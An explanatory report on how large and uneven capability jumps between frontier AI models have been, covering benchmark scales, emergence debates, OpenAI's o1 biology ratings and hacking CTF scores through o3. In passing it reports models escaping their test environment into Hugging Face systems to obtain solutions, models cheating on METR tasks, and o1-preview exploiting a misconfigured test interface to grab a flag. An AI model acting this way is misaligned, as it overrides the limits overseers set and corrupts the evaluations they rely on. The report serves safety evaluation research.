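# How Large and How Uneven Capability Jumps Between Frontier AI Model Generations Have Been

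## What counts as a capability jump and how it is measured

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build many of them, and each company often replaces its leading model. Each new leading model from a developer counts as a new generation, whatever its version number, and is compared with the leading model it replaces. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, topped a ranking of general capability for roughly a year. No model since has led for much more than three months, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026), a newsletter from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress.

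Since 2023 the same companies have published safety frameworks. Their central rule is that when a model reaches a given level of dangerous ability, called a capability threshold, the company applies specific safeguards. A threshold might be the ability to give a person with little training real help towards a biological weapon, and the safeguards might be tighter security around the model and filters on its answers.

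Such a rule works only if the company notices X coming. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) identify two assumptions behind it: that a model which fails to show an ability in tests probably cannot do harm with it, and that testers will see a weaker, precursor ability before the dangerous one arrives. The second assumption depends on how large the steps between models are. Developers allow for some improvement with a safety buffer, a margin below the threshold, and sometimes schedule tests by effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms. If one generation goes from no warning sign to well past the threshold, neither the buffer nor the test schedule gives the company extra time to respond.

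Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, put the problem of noticing into a formula. They order tests by the severity of the danger each can detect, and take the highest level a model passes as the estimate of how dangerous it is. If the true level is y and the threshold is y\*, the chance that testers miss the crossing is

exp( −∫ r(u) du ), with the integral running from y\* to y,

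where r is the sensitivity of the tests at each level. With even coverage, the chance of a miss shrinks exponentially as the model moves beyond the threshold. If nobody has written tests for the levels just above it, r is zero there, and the crossing goes unnoticed until a model has cleared the whole gap. So a large jump is easier to detect than a small one, but by then the model is already far over the line.

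### The tests

Developers and outside testers look for these abilities with dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could help cause severe harm. Skill alone is a poor guide to danger, because someone with a perfect explanation of uranium enrichment from a model would still need centrifuges. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls a capability dangerous when it materially weakens a constraint on some credible path to harm.

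The cheapest tests are multiple-choice questions. A biology question might describe a failed cell culture and offer four explanations, one of them correct. Random guessing scores 25%. A high score shows that a model has knowledge, but not that anyone could use it in a laboratory.

The common test of hacking ability is the capture-the-flag challenge (CTF), in which the model must break into a prepared system and find a hidden string. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, sorts its CTFs into four tiers, from "Technical non-expert" to "Expert". A cyber range is a more demanding test, in which the model must find and carry out a whole chain of attack steps without help in a simulated network of several machines. The Institute scores its ranges by the average number of steps completed (Epoch AI, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, 2026).

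Human uplift trials come closest to measuring how much a model helps people in practice, but they cost the most. Researchers give one group a model and another only ordinary tools, then compare how far each gets with a task. The results can depend heavily on which endpoint they measure. In one study that CSIS describes, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people using the internet alone. A separate trial with 153 participants tested mid-2025 models in a real laboratory and found no significant effect on completing the multi-stage work.

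All of these tests depend on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools, fine-tuning and running time that testers use to bring out a model's full ability. Barnett and Thiergart describe a benchmark of software vulnerabilities on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of buffer overflows, a class of memory error. A different team gave the same model better tools and a better workflow, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them with several attempts. Test results are therefore lower bounds, because a pass shows that a model has an ability, but a failure may only mean that testers have not yet found how to elicit it.

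### Three units for a jump

The simplest measure of a capability jump is the change in benchmark score, in percentage points. A model that solves 50% of a CTF set after its predecessor solved 30% has gained 20 points. Anyone can check this figure, and it relates to actual tasks. But a 20-point gain on an easy set isn't equivalent to the same gain on a hard one, and going from 75% to 95% may take more improvement than going from 40% to 60%.

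To compare steps across tests, researchers place models on a common scale. The usual method is item response theory, which psychometricians developed to compare students who had sat different exams. It gives each student an ability and each question a difficulty, and links them with a logistic curve:

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

θ is the student's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is the slope, which governs how sharply the chance rises as ability passes difficulty. When θ equals b, the chance is exactly one half.

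The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies this curve to AI, with whole benchmarks in place of single questions. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula as

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and α the benchmark's slope. Nobody observes any of these three directly. Epoch collects a large table of published scores and estimates all the values together, looking for those that best account for the table.

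Many scores in the table are missing, but the method still works because different benchmarks have been run on some of the same models. Suppose models A and B took an easy test, and B and C took a hard one. B's two scores link the tests, so A and C can be placed on one scale even though they never took the same test. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the approach, used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairings. GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and 1% on a mock version of an American mathematics competition. GPT-5 scored around 90% on the competition problems, in Epoch AI's data, and about a quarter on FrontierMath, which is harder still. None of these tests measures the full gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 well on its own.

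The numbers are arbitrary, since adding ten to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predicted scores unchanged. Epoch AI therefore fixes two models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and measures everything else relative to them. On that scale, the original GPT-4 scores 126 and GPT-5.5 Pro, from April 2026, scores 162. From December 2025 to June 2026, however, each new record-holder added only about one to three points, and the 90% interval around each score was roughly four to six points wide, so one generation's advance can be hard to tell from noise.

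Epoch AI says a 10-point step on its general capability index should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* disputes this, arguing that, as with IQ, the size of the intervals comes from the statistical assumptions, and that a tendency to score well on benchmarks is a distorted measure of real capability. The objection seems right for comparisons between distant models, but less damaging for models a few months apart that took many of the same tests. A more serious limit for this report is that the general index contains almost no hacking benchmarks, which Epoch covers in a separate index, so a model can gain little on the general index while improving greatly at a dangerous skill.

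Another common scale uses human working time. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, defines the time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that a model completes with a given reliability, usually 50%. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff run each model six times on each of more than a hundred software tasks, fit a logistic curve of success against human task length, and find the length at which the curve gives a 50% success rate. Models usually finish these tasks several times faster than a person, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the model works for two hours. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so it also does not mean that the model can do any two-hour job. The two scales agree fairly well. Ho and colleagues found that estimated capability accounted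 for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, and when Epoch launched the ECI, five points roughly matched a doubling of the time horizon.

The last unit, months ahead of trend, is the most useful for a company planning safeguards. It measures how long before or after a model's release a trend line through past record-holders reaches the model's score. When GPT-5.5 Pro came out on April 23, 2026, Epoch AI's trend line was at 160.1. The line reaches the model's score of 161.7 in early June, so the model was about six weeks early. Given the uncertainty in its score, it could have been anywhere from a month late to four months early.

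The size of a lead in months also depends on the trend line it is measured against. Epoch's line for reasoning models rises 14 points a year, compared with 6 for the models before them. Reasoning models are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a long chain of thought before answering. At the slower pace, GPT-5.5 Pro's lead of 1.6 points would count as three months. Epoch's estimate that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead in hacking also depends on a trend line, in this case one that starts in early 2025.

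Detecting a change in the trend line itself is harder. In simulations, Ho and colleagues could detect a doubling in the pace of progress within two or three months, but their method also reported a speed-up 38% of the time when there was none.

### How steady progress looks like a leap

The logistic curve matters for every score in a developer's report. If each model in a series improves on the last by one logit on a benchmark, the natural unit of the curve, then α(C − D) rises by one with each model.

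| Ability relative to difficulty, in logits | Expected score | Gain over the previous model |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 5% | – |
| −2 | 12% | 7 points |
| −1 | 27% | 15 points |
| 0 | 50% | 23 points |
| +1 | 73% | 23 points |

Each row represents the same improvement, but a reader who saw only the scores would say that progress was slow at first and then sped up. Above 73% the gains shrink again, and the same reader might conclude that the models were reaching a limit.

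The steeper a benchmark's slope, the less time models take to move from low scores to high ones. Epoch AI compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, a model needs to gain about 13 ECI points to go from 20% to 80%. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, it needs about 35. At 14 points a year, that takes eleven months on ARC-AGI and two and a half years on WeirdML, so the same models' progress would look far more like a jump on ARC-AGI.

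Repeated attempts distort scores in another way. Testers often report pass@k, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts. OpenAI has used pass@12 for its professional-level CTFs. If every attempt has the same chance p of success and the attempts are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose one model succeeds 2% of the time on a single try and its successor 10%. Both look weak on a single-try measure, and the gain is eight percentage points. On pass@12, the chance that at least one of twelve independent tries succeeds, the score rises from about 22% to about 72%, a gain of fifty points. Which gain matters more depends on whether an attacker can try twelve times unnoticed or gets only one chance before an alarm goes off.

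Real attempts are rarely independent. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. More attempts help only on the tasks with mixed results. If a model scores 10% because it always solves one task in ten and never solves the others, its pass@12 is also 10%. The formula therefore gives an upper bound on the benefit of repeated attempts.

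### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers have argued about whether sudden jumps are real. Wei and colleagues (2022) described "emergent abilities", such as multi-step reasoning, on which models score at chance up to some scale and then abruptly score well above chance. Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) replied that the suddenness might come from how the abilities were scored. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the exchange, scores on all-or-nothing measures such as exact match jump, while scores on smoother measures, such as the probability a model assigns to each correct word, improve gradually across the same models.

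Later work partly supports both sides. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) forecast the rise in performance on four tasks that Wei and colleagues had labelled emergent, using only models that scored barely above chance. The rise was steep but smooth. According to the paper, a steep curve looks like a break when it is plotted from five models spread over many orders of magnitude in scale.

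However, Du and colleagues, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), rescored two exam-style benchmarks with continuous measures and still found a tipping point once a model's error in predicting text fell below a certain level. Chance may also play a part. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), experiments on small and partly retrained models produced sharp jumps in some training runs and gradual gains in others, even though the runs differed only in their random starting point. The probability of acquiring the skill changed smoothly with scale. If frontier models behave like this, a developer could forecast that probability well and still be surprised by whether a particular model has the skill.

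The finding most relevant to hacking comes from a Korean-language reasoning test. *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) covers 19 models whose scores stayed near zero until training computation reached about 2 × 10^25 operations, then rose sharply. Yet a simple regression on the weaker models correctly predicted how the stronger ones would do at every step except the last, which was plain division. The likely explanation is that errors accumulate from step to step.

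A cyberattack has the same structure if it takes ten steps and all must succeed. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the attack in 11% of runs. At 90% per step it completes 35%, and at 95% it completes 60%. A modest improvement in per-step accuracy, from 80% to 95%, therefore raises the completion rate more than fivefold.

Schaeffer's argument implies that a company that tracks completed steps may be able to foresee the rise in completed attacks. But a network's owner loses nothing to an intruder who stalls at step seven and may lose everything to one who reaches step ten, so the all-or-nothing measure tracks the harm, despite its statistical faults. Models can therefore cross a threshold defined by completed attacks within a single generation, even without a jump in the underlying skill.

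### Other things that can look like a jump, or hide one

A model's measured gain can change when the test or the analysis changes. OpenAI ran its CTFs in one setup for o3 and earlier models and in a refactored one from GPT-5 onwards, so Epoch AI treats the results as two separate benchmarks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that after METR enlarged its task suite in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time for time horizons since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting a curve-fitting mistake in early March lowered the estimated horizons of some recent models by up to 20%.

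Better elicitation can be mistaken for a better model. GPT-4 Turbo's rise from 5% to 71% would have looked like a historic generational leap if the two scores had come from successive releases. Safeguards can make a strong model look weak. When independent testers tried Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its protective filters blocked some harmless benchmark tasks. Testers could either count a blocked task as a failure or let an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer instead. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that one firm, Artificial Analysis, recorded the older model answering on roughly 8% of tasks.

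Leaked answers are an old problem in benchmarking because a model trained on a test's questions and solutions may score well from memory. Even without a leak, developers can tune a model towards well-known benchmarks. By 2026 models had begun to find answers themselves. In July of that year, OpenAI disclosed that models under test had broken out of their isolated environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, partly to obtain solutions to the test they were taking. Smaller-scale cheating can also make a measurement unreliable. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded those runs, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR endorsed none of these estimates.

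Saturation mostly hides jumps. A test is saturated when scores are so close to the highest achievable score that it no longer separates models, and that maximum may be well below 100%. ExploitGym tests whether models can take control of software through 898 known vulnerabilities, but it estimates that only 60% to 70% of them make this possible, so a score of 65% may be perfect. METR's suite has a similar problem because only five of its 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, and METR calls measurements above that length unreliable. Understanding AI noted that the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. A model that had doubled its predecessor's horizon and one that had barely improved on it could both fall within that range.

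Finally, one name can cover several versions of a model. Companies keep training a model while outsiders test it, and an early checkpoint may be much weaker than the version customers receive. Epoch AI found that some people who thought Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was no better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were looking at results for an early checkpoint, which was much weaker than the April version. METR's time horizon for Mythos Preview also comes from that early checkpoint.

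## From GPT-4 to o1: the first reasoning models, 2023 to 2024

OpenAI has replaced each of GPT-4, GPT-4o and o1 several times, and their scores don't indicate what a model can do at the end of 2026. The step from GPT-4o to o1 still matters because it is an early case of a new training method moving a frontier model up a level on its developer's risk scale, and because the evidence for the new rating drew detailed public criticism.

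### What GPT-4 and GPT-4o could do

GPT-4 came out in March 2023, nine months before OpenAI had a scale to rate it on. The available findings come from red teamers, experts who try to misuse a model before its release. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), GPT-4 sometimes saved them several hours of research on weapons questions compared with a search engine, with no loss of accuracy. But many answers were too vague to use, and longer answers contained more mistakes. GPT-4 could also explain some security flaws in a program if the code fit into its input, but it did poorly at turning those flaws into working attacks.

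OpenAI followed up on biology with a controlled trial, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). It recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. Everyone completed five written tasks, one for each stage of creating and releasing a biological threat, and graders who did not know which answers had involved GPT-4 scored them for accuracy out of ten. GPT-4 added 0.88 points for the experts and 0.25 for the students, but neither gain was statistically significant. The students' figure may be too low, because they had the ordinary GPT-4 and lost time trying to get around its refusals, while the experts had a special version that answered everything. OpenAI called the result "at most a mild uplift"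 and noted that the trial tested only access to information, not laboratory work.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) rated models low, medium, high or critical in four domains: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. In the CBRN domain, a low rating meant that a model was about as useful as a textbook or a search engine. A medium rating meant that it gave meaningfully better help to experts who wanted to recreate a known threat. A high rating meant that it gave that kind of help to anyone with basic training, such as an introductory undergraduate course, or that it let an expert develop a new kind of threat.

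The line between medium and high mattered most because OpenAI could release a medium-risk model as it was, but had committed to holding back a high-risk one until safeguards reduced the remaining risk to medium.

OpenAI rated GPT-4o's risk as low for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, cybersecurity and autonomy, and as borderline medium for persuasion. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI's safety report on the model, covers 172 capture-the-flag hacking challenges. Given ten attempts at each, GPT-4o solved 19% of the high-school challenges, none at college level and 1% at professional level. METR tested it on 86 longer tasks in software, machine learning and hacking, and found no significant increase in ability over GPT-4. Seventeen months after GPT-4's release, OpenAI's tests showed little sign of a jump in dangerous skills.

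### How o1 differed

OpenAI released an early version called o1-preview on September 12, 2024, and the full o1 on December 5.

A language model does roughly the same amount of calculation for every token, or fragment of a word, that it writes. It can therefore do very little calculation on a hard question if it has to answer straight away. Writing out its working first lets it do more, spread over thousands of tokens, with each step able to build on earlier ones. People had already got older models to do this by asking them to think step by step, and OpenAI trained o1 to do it well.

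OpenAI has published few details of its method, but reinforcement learning on chains of thought generally runs in a loop. The model attempts a problem many times, writing out its reasoning each time. A grader scores the attempts, for instance by comparing the final answers with a known solution. Training then makes the kind of reasoning that scored well more likely, and the loop repeats with new problems. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 learned to catch its own mistakes, split hard steps into easier ones and drop an approach that was failing. According to *o1 a technical primer*, nobody gave o1 an explicit search procedure. Any trying and backtracking happens in the text the model writes.

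OpenAI found that o1's accuracy rose steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think on each question. Both trends were measured against computation on a logarithmic scale, so each equal gain in accuracy required multiplying the computation. Results on AIME, a difficult American mathematics exam for high-school students, show how much of the improvement came from training. With one attempt per problem, GPT-4o solved 9%, o1-preview 45% and o1 74%. When OpenAI let each model answer 64 times and took the most common answer, o1 rose to 83% but GPT-4o only to 13%, so repeated attempts did not make up for GPT-4o's not having learned to reason.

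A measure based on pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text, can miss gains like these. In 2023 the size of that phase seemed a fair proxy for ability. GPT-4 averaged 73.7% on the multiple-choice parts of the exams OpenAI gave it before the later stages of training, and 74.0% after them. But OpenAI attributed o1's improvement to what came after pre-training.

If a developer spends 100 units of computation on pre-training and 10 on reinforcement learning, the reinforcement learning raises total training computation by only a tenth. (These numbers are invented, as OpenAI has not published o1's.) That total excludes the computation spent on answering. The same model uses about fifty times as much computation to answer when it writes 10,000 tokens of working before a 200-token answer as when it writes only the answer.

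Effective compute is meant to account for better algorithms, but converting o1's method into an equivalent amount of pre-training would require estimating how much larger GPT-4o would need to be to match o1's score. That estimate depends on the test. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, o1 beat GPT-4o by 33 points in physics, nearly 25 in chemistry and 8 in biology. (The biology set is very small. OpenAI's majority-vote scores are consistent with 19 questions, so one more right answer is worth about five points.) A single figure for effective compute would hide those differences. OpenAI's framework also called for new tests after a "major algorithmic breakthrough", not only after a doubling of effective compute, but that provision helps only if someone recognises the breakthrough.

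### The biology scores, test by test

The unevenness is just as clear in the tests OpenAI used to judge biological risk. OpenAI (2025) repeated several of o1's results in the system card for o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model. Further figures for o1-preview come from a critique by Luca Righetti, who then worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that had funded two of the tests.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview or o1 | Human comparison |
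|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, multiple choice | 41% | 59% (o1) | 40% (average) |
| ProtocolQA, multiple choice | 57% | 81% (o1-preview) | 79% (experts with internet search) |
| BioLP-Bench, short answers | 17% | 36% (o1-preview) | 38% (experts) |
| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | 67% | 69% (o1-preview) | 63% (80th-percentile PhD expert), 80% (expert consensus) |
| Cloning scenarios, multiple choice | 39% | 39% (o1-preview) | 60% (experts) |
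| ProtocolQA, open-ended | – | about 23% (both) | 42% (median expert), 54% (expert consensus) |

The virology test has 350 questions from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio about what went wrong in an experiment and how to fix it, some of which involve images. GPT-4o scored 41%, close to the human average of 40% reported in the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), and o1 scored 18 points higher than GPT-4o. On BioLP-Bench, which asks about mistakes in laboratory protocols, o1 gained about as many points and more than doubled GPT-4o's score.

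o1-preview barely improved on GPT-4o in tacit knowledge, scoring 69.1% to GPT-4o's 66.7%. GPT-4o had already reached 69% in its own system card, where OpenAI took the consensus of ten answers. The questions are meant to be obscure to anyone who has neither contacts in the field nor experience trying the protocol. A likely explanation for the small gain is that reasoning helps much less when the answer is a fact few people have written down than when it follows from what the model already knows.

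That doesn't explain why o1-preview did no better than GPT-4o on the cloning scenarios. These require a test-taker to follow pieces of DNA through a series of cutting and joining steps, so working step by step should help. Righetti noticed that four of the five results OpenAI reported for this test were exactly 39.4%, which may point to a fault in the measurement.

Model performance on ProtocolQA depended on the form of the question. In the original version, a test-taker reads a laboratory protocol containing an error and picks the correction from a list. o1-preview matched experts on this version. OpenAI then made 108 of the questions open-ended and had 19 scientists with PhDs answer them too. o3-mini scored 23% on these, and o1 and o1-preview scored about the same, little more than half the median expert's score. The card's text gives no figure for GPT-4o, so the size of the jump on this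 version is unclear, but every model scored below the experts.

The American and British AI Safety Institutes, both government bodies, tested o1 before its release. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* describes it as largely on par with earlier models. On multiple-choice biology research questions, the American institute found it generally comparable to the best of them. The comparison group included o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet as well as GPT-4o, so an 18-point lead over GPT-4o could easily disappear in that comparison. The test version also had trouble using software tools, and US AISI and UK AISI (2024) warned that a version better optimised for tools might do better on many of the tests.

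### The rating and its critics

OpenAI raised its CBRN risk rating from low for GPT-4o to medium for o1 and o1-preview. It rated both o1 models medium for persuasion and low for cybersecurity and autonomy, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI classifies o1 AI models as "medium risk" for persuasion and bioweapons*. Under OpenAI's framework, a model's overall rating was its highest rating in any domain. GPT-4o was already rated medium overall because of persuasion, so the overall rating did not change.

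The low rating for cybersecurity fits the test results fairly well. In the joint government test, o1 solved 45% of 40 public hacking challenges, compared with 35% for the best earlier model, and the additional challenges it solved were all in cryptography. In one unusual case in OpenAI's own tests, a challenge failed to start properly, and o1-preview found a misconfigured control interface, used it to launch an altered copy of the target and had that copy print the hidden string. OpenAI regarded this as harmless, and the test infrastructure stayed secure.

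The argument was over biology. OpenAI said the models could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, which is the definition of medium risk. It said they fell short of high risk because a novice would also need hands-on laboratory skills that the models could not replace. OpenAI was preparing a laboratory study with Los Alamos National Laboratory to test this directly, but released o1-preview before it was finished. In the meantime it relied on three multiple-choice tests: ProtocolQA, tacit knowledge and cloning scenarios.

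Righetti objects that a written test can rule out a dangerous ability only if it is clearly easier than the real task and the model clearly fails it. If the model passes, or if the test is harder than what a novice would need, the result does not settle whether the model has the ability.

ProtocolQA is probably easier than coaching a beginner through laboratory work, but o1-preview did as well as experts on it, so the result cannot rule out that the model could do such coaching. On tacit knowledge, OpenAI had not yet published an expert score to compare with the model's 69%, and Righetti suspected that the model might already be at expert level. The later o3-mini system card partly supports his suspicion. The 80th-percentile expert scored 63%, and nearly every model on OpenAI's chart did better, though none beat the experts' consensus score of 80%. GPT-4o, which was rated low, had already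 scored above 63%, so the test can hardly show that its successor should be rated below high.

On the remaining test, the cloning scenarios, o1-preview was well behind the experts, but a model could fail this test and still be a good laboratory coach. FutureHouse, the research organisation that wrote the test, designed it to see whether models could assist professional biologists. A question typically takes an expert 10 to 60 minutes with specialised software, which o1-preview did not have. Some biological and chemical threats also involve no cloning.

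Some evidence also suggested that a model's scores on its own understate what a person can do with it. Righetti pointed to OpenAI's long-form questions about biological threats, on which novices scored 20% to 30% with only the internet and 50% to 70% with GPT-4o. A month later OpenAI reported that GPT-4o alone scored near zero. The company may have changed the questions or the marking in between, so the gap is weak evidence at best. Still, a novice can ask follow-up questions, check a claim online and try again, and none of the three multiple-choice tests allowed for that.

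The criticism seems right about September 2024. OpenAI's tests supported a rating of at least medium but could not rule out high. The open-ended protocol questions were much better evidence against a high rating, because all the models clearly failed them and fixing a faulty protocol is close to what a coach would have to do. Even so, OpenAI described all these results as lower bounds.

Direct evidence on hands-on skills came later, and it mostly supports OpenAI's conclusion. In the Los Alamos pilot, published in December 2025 as *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues), ten employees with no laboratory experience had three days to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. On the first attempt, three of the five people with o1 succeeded, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If o1 made no difference,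 a gap at least that large in its favour would occur by chance about one time in four. After a second attempt, four of the o1 group had succeeded. The paper gives the internet-only group's total as three, but its account of the individual attempts adds up to two. Staff also helped participants who got stuck, so the pilot can't show how much o1 would help someone working alone.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, with Righetti as a senior author) reports the laboratory trial with 153 participants, which used stronger models than o1. Novices had eight weeks to work through the main steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless stand-ins. Only 5.2% of those with AI models completed the core sequence of steps, against 6.6% of those with the internet alone. So few succeeded that the trial could easily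 have missed a modest benefit, and people with AI models did tend to get further through the individual steps. But if the leading models of mid-2025 did not turn novices into competent virologists, o1 almost certainly did not either. A medium rating for o1 was probably correct, though OpenAI's tests could not have established it at the time.

The trial also partly supports the flat cloning score. Participants had little trouble getting usable instructions for growing cells, but the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong reagents for molecular cloning. Participants who used the models requested the right cloning materials no more often than those who searched the web.

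## o3-mini, deep research and o3: hacking scores in early 2025

OpenAI raised o1's risk rating in 2024 because of its biology results, but still rated its hacking ability low. Hacking ability then improved much faster. The share of professional-level capture-the-flag challenges that OpenAI's strongest released model could solve rose from 13% in December 2024 to 59% in April 2025.

| Model | Scores published | High school | Collegiate | Professional | Cyber rating |
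|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 19% | 0% | 1% | Low |
| o1 | December 2024 | 46% | 13% | 13% | Low |
| o3-mini | January 2025 | 61% | 21% | 21% | Low |
| Deep research, no browsing | February 2025 | 82% | 55% | 47% | Medium |
| o3 | April 2025 | 89% | 68% | 59% | Below high |

The scores are pass@12 (at least one success in twelve attempts), or pass@10 for GPT-4o.

### A new generation under a product's name

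The names in the table don't reliably show which generation a model belongs to. o3-mini, released on January 31, 2025, is a small, fast model that is much weaker at hacking than o3. Deep research is a ChatGPT feature that searches the web on a user's question and writes a report. It ran on an early version of o3 tuned for browsing, according to OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025). OpenAI didn't release o3 under its own name until April 16.

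The new generation therefore reached the public as a product, deep research. OpenAI rated o3-mini's cyber risk low on January 31. On February 25 it rated deep research medium, the first time any of its models had reached that level in cybersecurity. Subscribers to ChatGPT's Pro plan already had access to it. Dating the change by the release of o3 would put it seven weeks late. By April OpenAI had also dropped its low and medium levels, so in o3's system card it reported only that the model was below high.

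The medium rating did not hold up the release, but the company did promise more monitoring for serious hackers and harder tests. (The same card warned that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats.)

### What the test asks of a model

OpenAI used more than a hundred challenges from public hacking competitions. In a web challenge, a flawed application runs on another machine, and the model has to find the flaw, exploit it over the network and read a string stored on that machine. Other challenges involve breaking weak encryption or analyzing a compiled program to see how it works. At the collegiate and professional levels, an in-house expert kept only challenges that needed at least two linked steps and that nobody could solve by copying a textbook example.

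The model works on a Linux system with common hacking tools. It writes a command, the test software runs it and returns the output, and the model then decides what to do next. OpenAI allowed GPT-4o up to 30 of these rounds per attempt, and o1 and o3-mini up to 60. Every output takes up space in the model's context window, the amount of text it can work with at once. GPT-4o sometimes filled its window by printing a large file.

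In its system card for o3 and the smaller o4-mini, OpenAI (2025) attributes the higher scores to better tool use and to the models' ability to make use of long attempts. Evidence from earlier models fits that explanation. o1 did worse than o1-preview at all three levels, and OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024) attributes most of the gap to o1-preview being better at following instructions. The same card reports that METR tested an early o1 on other multi-step tasks and estimated that about 70% of the failures it saw were probably spurious, including cases where the model misused its tools.

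o3-mini had similar trouble. In one test, models had to reproduce code changes that OpenAI's own engineers had made. o3-mini scored 0%, and OpenAI suspected that the model was confused about its tools, because it kept calling one that did not exist even after repeated corrections.

A model that knows how to exploit a flaw but cannot operate its tools gets the same score as a model that knows nothing about the flaw. Once a new generation can use the tools properly, the score can rise steeply because the model can apply knowledge that earlier models may already have had. A low CTF score in 2024 was therefore weak evidence that a model was far below the next threshold. The gain is still real for an attacker, because knowledge that a model cannot apply is of little use.

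### How much of the rise came from the test

OpenAI changed its test several times over this period, and one of the largest score changes in the series occurred without a new model. In September 2024, OpenAI's *o1 system card* reported that the final o1-preview scored 43% on high-school challenges, 0% on collegiate ones and 7.3% on professional ones. By December, after OpenAI had updated its method, o1-preview's scores were 50%, 25% and 16%. The 25-point rise at collegiate level is larger than the gain from o1 to o3-mini at any level. The collegiate set was much smaller than the professional one, so a few extra solutions could change its score a lot.

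That change came before the o1 result in the table, so it cannot explain the rise from o1 to o3. The GPT-4o row is hard to compare with the rest because of that change and because GPT-4o had fewer attempts and half as many rounds.

OpenAI later repaired some challenges that failed to start or had other bugs, and used the repaired versions from o3-mini onwards. o1's scores may therefore be too low in comparisons with later models. But the repairs covered less than 10% of the set, so unless nearly all of them were at the professional level, they can account for only a small part of a 46-point rise. They cannot explain any of the jump from o3-mini's 21% to deep research's 47%, because OpenAI tested both after the repairs.

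OpenAI may also have slightly changed how it scores repeated attempts. It describes twelve attempts at each task for o1 and o3-mini, but sixteen for deep research and o3, with the score taken "over the best set of rollouts" (a rollout is one complete attempt). If that means the best twelve of the sixteen, one success in sixteen is enough to count as a solution, whereas a random choice of twelve would include that success only three times in four. This affects only challenges that a model solves very rarely, so it probably adds a few points at most.

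OpenAI also adjusted the tools and settings by hand to get better results from an internal version of deep research that had not been through safety training, but only when that version had no web access. The scores in the table are for the released version, which did not get this help, so the adjustment doesn't inflate the jump. It does make comparisons between the two versions unreliable.

Web access had a much larger effect. With browsing on, the released version solved 92% of high-school challenges, 91% of collegiate ones and 70% of professional ones. The challenges came from public competitions, so people had posted solutions online, and deep research was built to find such material. In some attempts it found the hidden string in a published solution. In others it came across part of a solution, or the challenge's source code, without looking for an answer.

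OpenAI measured the damage by removing every attempt in which the model had found such help, and then calculating the chance of success on a single try. (It could not use the twelve-attempt measure because some challenges no longer had twelve clean attempts.)

| Level | Single-try success with browsing | After removing contaminated attempts |
|---|---|---|
| High school | 62.9% | 59.1% |
| Collegiate | 56.8% | 39.0% |
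| Professional | 29.6% | 17.7% |

At the professional level, the correction cut the measured success rate by two-fifths. The corrected rate was within the margin of error of the score without browsing, so OpenAI concluded that web access had probably not made the model better at hacking. OpenAI's later comparisons, including the one for o3, leave out browsing.

Even the scores without browsing could be somewhat too high, because a model's training data may have included some of the solutions.

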